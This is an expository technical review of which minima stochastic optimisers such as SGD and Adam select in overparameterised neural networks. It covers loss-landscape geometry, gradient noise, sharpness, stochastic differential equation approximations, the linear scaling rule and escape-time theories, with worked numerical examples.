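# Which minima stochastic training of neural networks selects, and the role of optimizer noise

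## Many solutions fit the training data: the problem and its terms

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the loss, a measure of its error on a set of training examples, is low. A large network usually has very many parameter settings that reach the same low loss, so the training algorithm, or optimiser, determines which of them the network ends up with as well as how quickly the loss falls. Implicit bias is a preference among solutions with equally low loss that comes from the training procedure rather than from the loss itself. The common optimisers, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and Adam, estimate each step from a small random batch of examples. A long-standing hypothesis holds that this randomness moves training towards solutions around which the loss rises slowly, and that such solutions do better on new data.

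### Why the solutions form a surface

Each training example sets one condition on the parameters, which is that the network's output for that example must equal the target. A network is overparameterised when it has more parameters than conditions. With p parameters and N examples, each condition generally removes one dimension from the space of parameter settings, leaving p − N dimensions. Cooper proved a version of this count in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (2018). For networks with smooth activation functions and one output, the zero-loss settings, if any exist, form a smooth surface of dimension p − N, possibly after an arbitrarily small change to the data. Cooper proved that such settings exist when the last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are examples. In *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020), Cooper expects them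 to exist at much smaller widths too, but does not prove it.

The smallest example has two parameters and one training example. A model multiplies its input by x and then by y, and must output 1 when the input is 1. Its loss is

L(x, y) = ½(xy − 1)²

and the minimisers form the curve xy = 1, which has dimension 2 − 1 = 1. The points (1, 1) and (4, ¼) both lie on it.

The dimension of the zero-loss surface does not determine whether it is connected. The curve xy = 1 has two branches, one with both parameters positive and one with both negative, and no zero-loss path joins them. Adding a second hidden unit makes such a path possible. The output is then x₁y₁ + x₂y₂, and the settings (x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂) = (cos t, cos t, sin t, sin t) have zero loss for every t, because cos²t + sin²t = 1. As t runs from 0 to π, the path goes from (1, 1, 0, 0) to (−1, −1, 0, 0). *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in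 Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) gives a general result of this kind. If a network has just enough neurons to reach zero loss, and its solution is unique apart from the order of the neurons, then adding one neuron to each layer joins the separate reordered copies into a single zero-loss surface.

For trained networks of practical size, the evidence is experimental. *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs* (2018) reported that simple curves of nearly constant loss connect independently trained image classifiers, even though the straight line between them crosses a region of high loss. This is called mode connectivity. Symmetry causes part of the high loss on the straight line, because reordering a layer's neurons changes the network's parameters but not its function. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025)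 allowed for a wider class of symmetries and found straight paths with little or no barrier between independently trained models, including GPT-2 language models.

These paths have low loss, which is a weaker condition than zero loss. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, trained GPT-2 models of 30 to 50 million parameters with AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the parameters steadily. On one dataset, a path with a single bend cut the highest rise in validation loss between two such models from 0.34 to 0.05. The loss itself, where reported, stays near 3.5 along the path, so the models are far from fitting their data exactly. The paper also constructs a network with two hidden neurons whose zero-loss set consists of separate pieces. One piece contains the solutions compatible with AdamW's implicit bias, and another contains those compatible with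 the bias of Muon, a newer optimiser. Every path between these two sets of solutions must reach a loss of at least ½.

Connectedness is therefore well supported for many architectures but proved for only a few. *Model Merging* (2026), a review, cautions that an early proof for single-layer networks is not a general theorem for deep ones. Theorists mostly assume the properties they need. The minimiser manifold is a connected surface of parameter settings that all reach the lowest training loss. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (Li, Wen and Lyu, 2025) states the usual assumption that this surface is smooth and bounded, and that the loss curves upwards in the same number of directions at every point on it. The paper cites mode connectivity as the motivation. Even the curve xy = 1 satisfies the assumption only in part, because each branch extends to infinity.

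### Equal training loss, different behaviour

Every point on xy = 1 computes the same function, since the output depends only on the product. In larger models, solutions with equal loss can compute different functions. For example, a linear model might have output w₁u₁ + w₂u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are two features of the input. If the two features are equal in every training example and the target is their common value, every pair of weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 fits the training data perfectly. On a new input with u₁ = 1 and u₂ = 0, the output is w₁, which can be any number. If the features stand for an object's shape and colour, the training data don't determine which one the model will follow. The same ambiguity allows goal misgeneralisation, in which a model trained on a correct signal competently pursues an unintended goal.

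*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) compared language models with the same pre-training loss, their average error at predicting words, and found that they performed differently on later tasks. Models tended to improve on these tasks with further training even after the loss had converged, and models from standard training did better than models from an adversarial procedure. Both comparisons hold the architecture fixed, which suggests that the training algorithm caused the differences. Larger models also did better than smaller ones at equal loss, but that comparison does not isolate the effect of the algorithm.

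*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) deliberately trained several models that perform alike on data resembling the training set but behave differently on other data. The number of such models that can be trained indicates how far the data are from determining a unique solution. One model's good performance on unfamiliar data may therefore be due to chance.

### The optimisers

Write θ for the list of all parameters and ℓ(θ; ξ) for the loss on one example ξ. The training loss L(θ) is the average of ℓ over the training set, and its gradient ∇L(θ) points in the direction in which L rises fastest. At step k the optimiser draws a batch of B examples and averages their gradients:

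gₖ = (1/B) · [∇ℓ(θₖ; ξ₁) + … + ∇ℓ(θₖ; ξ_B)]

The four standard optimisers differ in how they use gₖ. In the table, η is the learning rate, β₁ and β₂ are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how slowly old gradients lose influence, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Squares, roots and divisions apply to each parameter separately.

| Optimiser | Kept from step to step | Update |
|---|---|---|
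| SGD | nothing | θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η gₖ |
| SGD with momentum | uₖ₊₁ = β₁uₖ + gₖ | θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η uₖ₊₁ |
| RMSprop | vₖ₊₁ = β₂vₖ + (1 − β₂)gₖ² | θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η gₖ / (√vₖ₊₁ + ε) |
| Adam | mₖ₊₁ = β₁mₖ + (1 − β₁)gₖ, and vₖ₊₁ as in RMSprop | θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η m̂ₖ₊₁ / (√v̂ₖ₊₁ + ε) |

Momentum damps oscillations, and it lengthens the steps when successive gradients point in similar directions. If the gradient g stays constant, u approaches g/(1 − β₁), so with β₁ = 0.9 the steps approach ten times their length without momentum. An experiment that adds momentum and keeps η the same therefore also changes the effective step size.

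Hinton, Srivastava and Swersky (2012) introduced RMSprop in their lecture slides, *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*. They began with a method that uses only the sign of each gradient and explained why it fails with small batches. If a weight receives a gradient of +0.1 on nine batches and −0.9 on the tenth, the gradients cancel and the weight should stay roughly where it is, but the sign-only method moves it nine equal steps one way and one step back. RMSprop instead divides each gradient by a running average of recent magnitudes, which changes little from one batch to the next.

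Adam adds a running average of the gradient itself. Both averages start at zero and are too small at first, so *Adam* (Kingma and Ba, 2014) corrects them. After k + 1 steps, the corrected averages are m̂ = m/(1 − β₁ᵏ⁺¹) and v̂ = v/(1 − β₂ᵏ⁺¹). The paper's default settings are η = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸. If ε is negligible, multiplying every gradient by a constant leaves Adam's steps unchanged, and η roughly bounds how far any parameter moves in one step. Apart from the corrections, RMSprop is Adam with β₁ = 0. Some accounts of RMSprop put ε inside the square root.

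RMSprop and Adam are adaptive gradient methods, which rescale each parameter's step using its recent gradients. The matrix that rescales the steps is called the preconditioner. Here it is diagonal, with entries 1/(√v + ε).

### Gradient noise

Gradient noise is the difference between the gradient on a random batch and the gradient on the whole training set. For a single random example it is

z = ∇ℓ(θ; ξ) − ∇L(θ)

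The noise z has an average of zero because L is the average of ℓ. The noise covariance matrix Σ(θ) = E[zzᵀ], where E denotes the average over random draws, describes the noise's size and direction. Its diagonal entries give the variance of the noise in each parameter, and the other entries show which parameters the noise moves together.

The noise in a batch of B examples is the mean (z₁ + … + z_B)/B, and its covariance is 1/B² times the sum of E[zᵢzⱼᵀ] over all pairs i and j. If the draws are independent, every term with i ≠ j is zero. The B remaining terms each equal Σ, so the covariance is BΣ/B² = Σ/B. A batch a hundred times larger therefore makes the typical size of the noise ten times smaller. If the examples in a batch must all be different, the covariance is also multiplied by (N − B)/(N − 1). This factor is zero in full-batch training (B = N), where every step uses the whole training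 set and so has no sampling noise.

The loss L(x, y) = ½(xy − 1)² has only one training example, so it has no sampling noise either. Theorists often add label noise, which here is a random error δ in the target, redrawn at each step. On the curve xy = 1, the gradient is then −δ(y, x). If δ is +½ or −½ with equal probability, the summed variance of the two components is ¼(x² + y²), which is 0.5 at (1, 1) and about 4 at (4, ¼). The noise therefore differs between solutions, and on this curve it grows with the curvature.

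### Curvature and sharpness

The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, Hᵢⱼ = ∂²L/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ. Near a minimum θ*, a small displacement e raises the loss by about ½eᵀHe. The eigenvalues of H are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. On the curve xy = 1, the Hessian has rows (y², 1) and (1, x²). Its determinant, x²y² − 1, is zero, so its eigenvalues are 0 along the curve and x² + y² across it. This agrees with Cooper's general result of N positive and p − N zero eigenvalues.

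Sharpness is how fast the loss rises around a solution, and three measures of it are common.

| Measure of sharpness | Symbols | At (1, 1) | At (4, ¼) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace: the sum of the eigenvalues | tr H | 2 | about 16.1 |
| Largest eigenvalue | λ_max | 2 | about 16.1 |
| Worst case within a small radius ρ | max of L(θ* + e) − L(θ*) over all e no longer than ρ | about ρ² | about 8ρ² |

The trace determines the average rise in loss under small random displacements in all directions, while the largest eigenvalue determines the worst-case rise, which occurs along the steepest direction. The two are equal here because only one eigenvalue is non-zero, but in a large network they can differ greatly. For example, a minimum with ten directions of curvature 1 has the same trace as a minimum with a single direction of curvature 10, but its largest eigenvalue is 1 instead of 10.

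Moving far enough out along xy = 1 makes the curvature arbitrarily large, and Gan (2026) notes in *Product-Stability* that this holds for every loss of the form l(xy) with an upward-curving minimum. The output stays the same along the curve, which is one reason for the objections to sharpness as a predictor of generalisation.

### Drift and diffusion

One step of SGD changes the parameters by −η∇L(θ) − ηz, where z now stands for the noise of the whole batch. The average part of this motion is the drift, and the random spread around it is the diffusion. A stochastic differential equation (SDE) expresses the same division in continuous time:

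dθ = b(θ) dt + s(θ) dW

The vector b is the drift. W is a Wiener process, a continuous random path whose changes over separate intervals are independent, with mean zero and variance equal to the length of the interval. The matrix s sets the size and direction of the random motion. For SGD with one example per step, Li and colleagues give b = −∇L and s = √η Σ^½, where Σ^½ is the matrix square root of Σ. One step corresponds to a time of η, so the random part has covariance ηΣ × η = η²Σ per step, the same as that of −ηz. For batches of B examples, Σ/B replaces Σ.

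### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, retell the familiar argument that networks trained with SGD generalise better than networks trained on full batches because noise keeps SGD out of narrow minima and flatter minima generalise better. This argument makes three claims, and each needs different evidence.

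To find out which solution training reaches, researchers can train with different optimisers to the same loss and compare the results, or derive the end point from the update rule. The answer need not involve noise.

Optimisers can reach different minima even without gradient noise. For example, gradient descent and Adam can both start at (4, ½), off the curve, and use the exact gradient with very small steps. Plain gradient descent keeps x² − y² constant and stops on xy = 1 at about (3.98, 0.25), where the trace of H is 15.9. Adam with negligible ε moves both parameters at the same speed, keeps x − y constant, and stops at about (3.77, 0.27), where the trace is 14.25. Adam's solution is flatter by any of the three measures, and the whole difference comes from per-parameter scaling. Step size also limits where gradient descent can settle. A minimum is stable only if η is below 2/λ_max, so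 with η = 0.5 gradient descent can settle at (1, 1) but not at (4, ¼). An experiment shows that noise causes a difference only if it removes or changes the noise while keeping the step size, momentum, scaling, architecture and data the same.

Testing whether the selected property matters for new inputs requires comparing solutions on data outside the training set. On xy = 1, noise alone could move an optimiser from (4, ¼) to (1, 1), reducing the trace of H about eightfold without changing the model's output for any input.

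## Stochastic gradient descent as a stochastic differential equation

Most theories of how gradient noise selects a solution replace SGD's discrete steps with a continuous random path, which can then be used to calculate how far SGD wanders around a minimum and how long it takes to leave. The approximation is accurate for small learning rates over a limited number of steps, but some of the best-known conclusions about flat minima depend on using it well outside that range.

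### Matching one step of SGD

With one example per step, SGD's displacement −η∇L(θ) − ηz has mean −η∇L and covariance η²Σ. The conventional SDE matches both, to leading order, over a time η:

dθ = −∇L(θ) dt + √η Σ(θ)^½ dW

Halving the learning rate η doubles the number of steps per unit of time but divides the variance of each step's noise by four, so the total noise variance per unit of time halves. As η approaches zero, the noise therefore disappears and the dynamics become gradient flow, dθ/dt = −∇L(θ), the continuous-time version of full-batch gradient descent.

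The match is not exact. The slope changes along the continuous path during the interval η, which shifts the path's mean displacement by about ½η²H∇L. *Stochastic modified equations and adaptive stochastic gradient algorithms* (Li, Tai and E, 2015) cancels this shift by adding (η/4)|∇L|² to the loss in the drift. The SDE also replaces the distribution of z with a Gaussian. If the training set has only two examples, z takes just two values at any θ, and the SDE keeps only their mean and covariance.

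### What the approximation guarantees

The random batches of SGD and the random increments of W are unrelated, so individual runs of the two processes cannot agree. Li, Tai and E (2018), in *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I*, compare averages over many runs instead. For any sufficiently smooth function g of the parameters that grows no faster than a polynomial, they prove that

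|E g(θₖ) − E g(θ(kη))| ≤ Cη for every k up to T/η

Here θₖ is SGD's position after k steps, θ(kη) is the SDE's position at the corresponding time, and C does not depend on η. The function g might be the loss or the square of one parameter. An SDE that satisfies this bound is a weak approximation of order 1. The corrected drift improves the bound to Cη², which makes the approximation order 2. *Stochastic Modified Equations for Stochastic Gradient Descent in Infinite-Dimensional Hilbert Spaces* (2026) extends the η² rate to problems with infinitely many parameters and checks it numerically.

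The proof adds up one-step errors of order η² over T/η steps, which gives a total error of order η. T is fixed as η shrinks, so the guarantee covers a number of steps proportional to 1/η. With T = 10 and η = 0.01, that is 1,000 steps. The constant C depends on T, on the number of parameters and on how fast the gradients can change, and Li, Tai and E do not estimate it closely. Li, Malladi and Arora (2021) note in *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)* that in the worst case η must be exponentially small in T. The theorem therefore does not cover motion that takes 1/η² steps, such as slow drift along a manifold of minimisers.

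### Fluctuation around one minimum

The simplest test is a single parameter with loss L = ½λθ², where λ is the curvature, and noise of constant variance σ². One step of SGD gives θₖ₊₁ = (1 − ηλ)θₖ − ηz. If V is the variance of θ, it changes from one step to the next by

Vₖ₊₁ = (1 − ηλ)²Vₖ + η²σ²

Setting Vₖ₊₁ = Vₖ gives the exact stationary variance, ησ²/(λ(2 − ηλ)). For the SDE dθ = −λθ dt + √η σ dW, the variance obeys dV/dt = −2λV + ησ² and settles at ησ²/(2λ), which is too small by a factor of 2/(2 − ηλ). With η = 0.1 and σ = 1, the two variances compare as follows.

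| Curvature λ | Variance under SGD | Variance under the SDE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.053 | 0.050 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 2 |
| 15 | 0.0133 | 0.0033 | 4 |
| 19 | 0.053 | 0.0026 | 20 |

SGD's variance V falls as the curvature λ increases until ηλ = 1, where η is the step size. It then rises and grows without limit as ηλ approaches 2, where the minimum becomes unstable. The SDE has no such instability. Its average loss around the minimum, ½λV, equals ησ²/4 at every curvature, whereas with η = 0.1 and σ = 1 the average loss under SGD rises from 0.026 at λ = 1 to 0.5 at λ = 19. The finite step size and the noise together therefore disfavor sharp minima in a way the SDE misses.

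The linear SDE with constant noise is an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a standard model of a particle that a spring pulls back while random impacts push it about. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, used it to describe the late phase of training, when SGD fluctuates around a minimum. Its stationary distribution is Gaussian, with a covariance that grows with the learning rate and shrinks with curvature and batch size. Liu, Ziyin and Ueda (2020), in *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent*, solved the discrete problem exactly and showed that the fluctuations can be far larger than the continuous theory predicts. For many parameters and batches of B examples, the exact covariance V satisfies

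HV + VH − ηHVH = ηΣ/B

and dropping the term ηHVH gives the SDE's version. *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) derives the same relation for SGD near a minimum and finds it stable when η < 2/λ_max.

A more accurate SDE does not necessarily give a more accurate stationary variance. Li, Tai and E solve a case with loss θ² and two training examples, where the gradient noise is +2 or −2. The exact variance is η/(1 − η), the order-1 SDE gives η, and their order-2 SDE gives η/(1 + η), which is further from the exact value. All three agree to leading order in η, as the theorems require. Their simulation uses η = 0.005, so the exact and order-2 values differ by only 1%, and the averages of 5,000 runs match the prediction well. They also calculate when SGD stops descending and starts fluctuating, which is after about 264 steps when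 it starts from θ = 1.

Recent checks show the same dependence on step size. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026), a paper on the timing of training data, compares the expected final loss of a quadratic model under the SDE, the exact recursion and direct simulation, and the three results are almost identical. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) studies networks without non-linear activations and reports a mismatch between the predicted and simulated distributions at the end of training. Simulating the SDE with shorter time steps brought the variance closer to the prediction, which the paper treats as weak evidence that finite steps caused the mismatch.

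### What the noise term adds

In the one-parameter example, gradient flow predicts a stationary variance of zero. The error is about ησ²/(2λ), which is of order η, so gradient flow is also a first-order weak approximation of SGD. *A Comparison of Continuous-Time Approximations to Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ankirchner and Perko, 2024) proves this in general and shows that an SDE with almost any smooth noise term has the same order of accuracy. Using the correct Σ improves the constant in front of η. Gradient flow's error contains a term that accumulates Σ along the path, and the conventional SDE removes exactly that term.

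In linear regression with noisy targets, Ankirchner and Perko find that the best approximation of SGD depends on the batch size. For small batches it is the SDE whose noise varies with θ, for larger ones an SDE with constant noise, and for the largest ones gradient flow. The longer SGD fluctuates around the minimum, the larger the batch must be for gradient flow to be the best approximation. For Gaussian input features, the SDE with constant noise approximates SGD better than the conventional SDE, even though the conventional SDE's varying noise matches SGD's covariance at every point.

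Matching the covariance also matters for reasons that the order of accuracy does not capture. *Stochastic Differential Equations models for Least-Squares Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) argues that a useful SDE must reproduce the shape of SGD's noise, which is strongly degenerate when SGD trains on a finite data set. For squared error, each example's gradient is its prediction error times a direction set by that example. The noise therefore lies in the span of those directions and vanishes where the network fits every example exactly. SGD would stop at such a point, but an SDE with constant noise would keep moving.

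Li, Malladi and Arora observe that full-batch gradient descent, SGD and the SDE all converge to gradient flow at the same rate, so SGD should perform the same as full-batch training wherever the proofs apply. Since the two perform differently at common learning rates, those rates are probably too large for the proofs to apply, and evidence for the SDE has to come from experiments.

### The linear scaling rule

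With batches of B examples, the SDE becomes

dθ = −∇L(θ) dt + √(η/B) Σ(θ)^½ dW

The learning rate and the batch size now appear only as the ratio η/B. Multiplying both by the same factor κ leaves the equation unchanged, and SGD reaches a given time in 1/κ as many steps while processing the same number of examples. This is the linear scaling rule, which lets engineers spread large batches over many processors and, in theory, reach the same distribution of solutions.

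The one-parameter example shows where the rule breaks down. With λ = σ = 1, and η = 0.1 and B = 1 at κ = 1, the SDE gives a variance of 0.05 at every κ. The exact variance is 0.053 at κ = 1, 0.1 at κ = 10 and 0.2 at κ = 15, and it does not exist at κ = 20, where ηλ = 2.

Li, Malladi and Arora derive a similar limit for networks with normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network so that multiplying the weights by a constant does not change the output. In such networks the gradient is perpendicular to the weights, so every step of SGD lengthens them, while weight decay shortens them. Let w be the strength of the weight decay, R the average squared length of the weights, G the average squared full-batch gradient and N the average trace of the batch noise covariance. At equilibrium,

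SGD: (2 − ηw)wR = η(G + N)

SDE: 2wR = ηN

The SDE omits the contribution of G, because a very small move perpendicular to the weights leaves their length unchanged. When G equals N, the SDE accounts for only about half of the growth that weight decay must balance. Larger batches reduce N, so the approximation fails once the noise is too weak compared with the gradient. If R, G and N must stay within a factor C after allowing for the scaling, the rule cannot hold for κ above C²(1 + N/G). With C² = 2 and N/G = 9 in a baseline run, the limit is κ = 20.

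This prediction was tested on two image classifiers, PreResNet-32 and VGG-19. The rule counted as broken when the final test error was more than 1.2 times the best error. Measurements from one baseline run predicted the breaking point well.

The rule can also hold where the SDE fails, so its success does not confirm the SDE. Li, Malladi and Arora describe a case in which the gradient of each training example, at any θ, is a random whole number from a Poisson distribution. The distribution of the total displacement then depends only on how many examples SGD has processed, so the rule holds exactly. But the displacement is always a whole-number multiple of the original learning rate, whereas under the SDE it would be Gaussian.

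Some papers use the same ratio to draw conclusions about flatness. In the SDE, the average excess loss around a minimum is η·tr Σ/(4B). If Σ is proportional to H, a larger η/B at a given excess loss implies a smaller trace of H, and so a flatter minimum. *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD* (Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues, 2017) made an argument of this type and reported that a higher ratio went with wider minima and better generalisation in a range of networks. *How Many Factors Influence Minima in SGD?* (Luo and Wang, 2020) tested the relationships numerically. It found support for a general relation involving learning rate, batch size, Hessian and noise covariance, but concluded that the simpler version may not hold outside the special case for which it was derived. Since experiments that raise η/B usually also change the step size or the absolute amount of noise, the correlation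 does not show that the SDE's mechanism causes the flatness.

### Tests on neural networks

Simulating the SDE directly for a large network is impractical, because every small time step needs the full gradient and the noise covariance. Li, Malladi and Arora devised a cheaper method called stochastic variance amplified gradient (SVAG). It divides the learning rate by a whole number l and combines the losses L₁ and L₂ of two independent batches:

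½(1 + √(2l − 1))·L₁ + ½(1 − √(2l − 1))·L₂

The two weights sum to 1, so the average gradient stays the same. Their squares sum to l, so the noise covariance becomes l times larger. A step with learning rate η/l then has covariance (η/l)²·lΣ = η²Σ/l, so l steps together have the same covariance as one step of SGD. The method is SGD when l = 1 and converges to the conventional SDE as l increases. If the results do not change as l grows, neither the finite step size nor the non-Gaussian part of the noise affects them much.

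On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, SVAG's accuracy curves for PreResNet-32 barely changed as l rose when the batch size was 128 and the learning rate was 0.8. With both the batch size and learning rate eight times larger, SVAG converged to a different curve from SGD's, as expected from the noise-to-gradient condition. When the approximation failed in this way, SGD's performance degraded while the SDE's remained good. Matching accuracy curves do not establish that the parameter distributions match, as the paper acknowledges.

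A further experiment replaced SGD's noise with Gaussian noise of the same covariance, added to full-batch gradients. SGD reached 89.4% test accuracy and the Gaussian version 89.3%, compared with 75.5% for full-batch gradient descent without noise. The close match between the first two supports the use of Gaussian noise. The full-batch result is a poor measure of how much noise helps, because the paper attributes a sudden drop in that run to the interaction between normalisation and weight decay.

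Such tests used to be rare. *Unbiased and Sign Compression in Distributed Learning* (2025) states that most papers that model optimisers with SDEs either lack experimental validation or restrict it to artificial loss functions. *Adaptive Methods Are Preferable in High Privacy Settings* (2026) is more positive, citing work in which SDEs closely track their optimisers on several architectures, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. It also notes that the approximation can break down when η is large or when the gradient and covariance are not regular enough.

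### Escape from a basin

A basin is a region around a minimum from which gradient flow returns to that minimum. To leave it, SGD has to climb over a barrier, and only noise or a large step can carry it uphill. The physicist Hendrik Kramers calculated the average time a randomly moving particle needs to do this. For one parameter, constant noise and a barrier of height ΔL, his formula applied to the SDE gives

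τ ≈ 2π/√(λ_a λ_b) · exp(2BΔL/(ησ²))

λ_a is the curvature at the minimum, and λ_b is the size of the downward curvature at the top of the barrier. The formula holds when the exponent is large. With B = 100, η = 0.1, σ² = 1 and ΔL = 0.005, the exponent is 10, and doubling the batch size makes escape about 22,000 times slower.

In the escape-time formula, barrier height and noise appear in the exponent, but curvature appears only in the factor in front. With constant noise, doubling the curvature at the minimum shortens the escape time by a factor of only √2. The much stronger preference for flat minima requires noise that increases with curvature. For example, on the curve xy = 1 with random label errors of ±½, Σ equals ¼H. If σ² equals λ_a in the one-parameter formula, the exponent becomes 10/λ_a with the same numbers as before. Doubling the curvature from 1 to 2 then makes the escape about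 210 times faster.

Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020) base *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics* on this dependence of the noise on the Hessian. They claim that SGD favours flat minima exponentially more than sharp ones, and that the number of steps to escape a minimum grows exponentially with B/η. They criticise earlier theories for assuming noise that is the same at every point and in every direction.

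The direction of the noise matters because noise along a flat direction does little to raise the loss. Starting at a minimum, one step of noise raises the expected loss by about ½η²·tr(HΣ). Suppose one of 100 directions has curvature 100 and the others are flat. If noise with a total variance of 100 is spread evenly over all directions, tr(HΣ) is 100. If it all lies in the steep direction, tr(HΣ) is 10,000. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *The Anisotropic Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, derived a measure of this alignment between noise and curvature. They argued that SGD's noise meets the conditions for escaping minima faster than evenly spread noise, and supported this with experiments comparing SGD with full-batch gradient descent plus evenly spread noise.

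The exponential formula changes again if the noise depends on the loss. *Power-law escape rate of SGD* (2021) derives, with several approximations, a noise strength proportional to the loss L. Rescaling time then gives an equivalent problem with constant noise on the landscape log L. Because the exponential of a difference in log L is a power of a ratio of losses, the escape rate depends on a power of the ratio of the loss at the minimum to the loss at the barrier. The exponent depends on η, B, the curvature and the effective number of curved directions. SGD still favours flat minima with few curved directions, but the dependence is weaker than in the exponential formula.

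These calculations use the SDE for events that its approximation theorem does not cover. The escape time grows exponentially as η shrinks, while the theorem covers a fixed time T. Rare events also depend on the whole distribution of the noise. Suppose z can only be +σ or −σ and part of the barrier is steeper than σ. Every SGD step there goes downhill, so with small enough steps SGD never crosses the barrier. The SDE would eventually cross it because its Gaussian noise is unbounded.

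SGD can also fail to leave a bad region, whatever its settings. In simulations on a simple quadratic landscape, *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (2021) found that the best achievable escape rate fell towards zero as one parameter of the landscape approached zero. The best learning rate was neither very large nor very small. This result rules out a general law that noise lets SGD escape efficiently, but it does not refute the theories for typical networks.

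### The dispute over heavy-tailed noise

Escape would work differently if very large gradient errors were common. *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks* (Simsekli, Sagun and Gurbuzbalaban, 2019) proposes modelling the noise with α-stable distributions. The sum of n independent draws from such a distribution is typically n^(1/α) times as large as one draw. The distribution is Gaussian when α = 2, but when α is below 2 its variance is infinite, so Σ and the conventional SDE are undefined. A Lévy process, which can jump, then replaces the Wiener process. A particle can leave a basin in a single jump, so the escape time depends mainly on the basin's width rather than the height of its barrier. That would favour wide minima even if the noise were unrelated to curvature.

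The evidence came from fitting α to measured gradient noise. *On the Heavy-Tailed Theory of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports heavy tails in every configuration it tested. It also found that α barely changed with larger batches, although averaging many independent gradients with finite variance should bring the noise closer to Gaussian.

Xie and colleagues objected that the measurement assumes the same noise distribution for every parameter. Li, Malladi and Arora then proved that the method can give a heavy-tailed result for noise that is exactly Gaussian. The estimator compares the size of sums of many entries with the size of single entries, and correlated entries produce larger sums than independent ones. For example, if 100 parameters have Gaussian noise with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.1 between each pair, the sum of their noise has variance 100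 + 9,900 × 0.1 = 1,090, so its typical size is about 33. Since 33 is about 100^(1/1.32), the estimator gives an α of about 1.32 instead of the Gaussian value of 2.

This undermines the original measurements but does not show that gradient noise is Gaussian. For image classifiers, SGD and its Gaussian replacement reach nearly the same accuracy, which is stronger evidence because it shows that any remaining non-Gaussian noise hardly affected the outcome. Language models may differ. Li, Malladi and Arora cite measurements on BERT, an early language model, in which the estimated variance had not settled after ten million samples, and leave that case open.

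### Whether SGD escapes faster than Adam

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Theoretically Understanding Why SGD Generalizes Better Than ADAM in Deep Learning*, used Lévy-driven SDEs to compare the two optimisers. They derived an escape time of order

ε^(−α)/m(W)

where ε is a number below 1 that depends on the learning rate and m(W) measures the set of jumps that lead out of the basin. A smaller α means heavier tails and a faster escape. With ε = 0.01 and equal m(W), for example, an optimiser with α = 1.2 escapes about six times faster than one with α = 1.6. The authors measured heavier tails for SGD than for Adam, and concluded that SGD leaves sharp minima sooner and therefore generalises better.

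This conclusion depends on the noise being heavy-tailed, so the doubts about how to measure that noise apply here too. Gaussian noise gives a partly similar result for a different reason. RMSprop, which is Adam without the averaging of gradients, divides each gradient by √v. If noise dominates the gradients in the basin, √v is about σ/√B, and Kramers' exponent changes from 2BΔL/(ησ²) to 2√B·ΔL/(ησ). When σ² equals the curvature λ_a, SGD's exponent is proportional to 1/λ_a and RMSprop's to 1/√λ_a. If both exponents are 10 at λ_a = 1, doubling the curvature makes escape about 19 times faster for RMSprop and 210 times faster for SGD.

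On this calculation, SGD discriminates more strongly between sharp and flat basins. It may not escape any particular basin faster, because the same η produces very different step sizes in the two methods. The calculation also treats v as constant during the escape, although v would change as the gradients grew on the way up. We therefore cannot tell from either theory which optimiser leaves a given minimum first in practice.

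### Whether there are basins to escape from

All escape theories assume separate minima with barriers between them. If a path of nearly constant loss joins two solutions, as in the mode connectivity experiments, an optimiser can move from a sharp solution to a flat one without crossing a barrier. Kramers' formula also fails when the Hessian H has a zero eigenvalue at the minimum, because the many-parameter version contains the factor 1/√(det H), evaluated there, and the determinant is then zero.

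Despite this objection, barriers still exist between the two branches of xy = 1 and between the AdamW and Muon solutions of the two-neuron network. Low-loss paths may also be hard for an optimiser to find, since researchers construct them by searching for a way to connect two known end points. Escape times may therefore still matter early in training or between disconnected groups of solutions.

They cannot explain selection within one connected surface. On xy = 1, the points (4, ¼) and (1, 1) lie on the same branch, and the loss is zero everywhere along it. The noise from random label errors is perpendicular to the curve, so to first order it pushes SGD off the curve rather than along it. Any movement towards (1, 1) must come from smaller effects that accumulate over roughly 1/η² steps as SGD repeatedly leaves the curve and returns.

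## Stochastic differential equations for RMSprop and Adam

RMSprop and Adam divide each gradient by √v, where v is a running average of squared minibatch gradients, so gradient noise changes the length of a step as well as its direction. Two runs can reach the same parameters θ with different values of v and then take different steps, so an SDE for θ alone cannot describe these methods. The SDE for RMSprop needs v as a second state variable, and the SDE for Adam also needs m, the running average of gradients.

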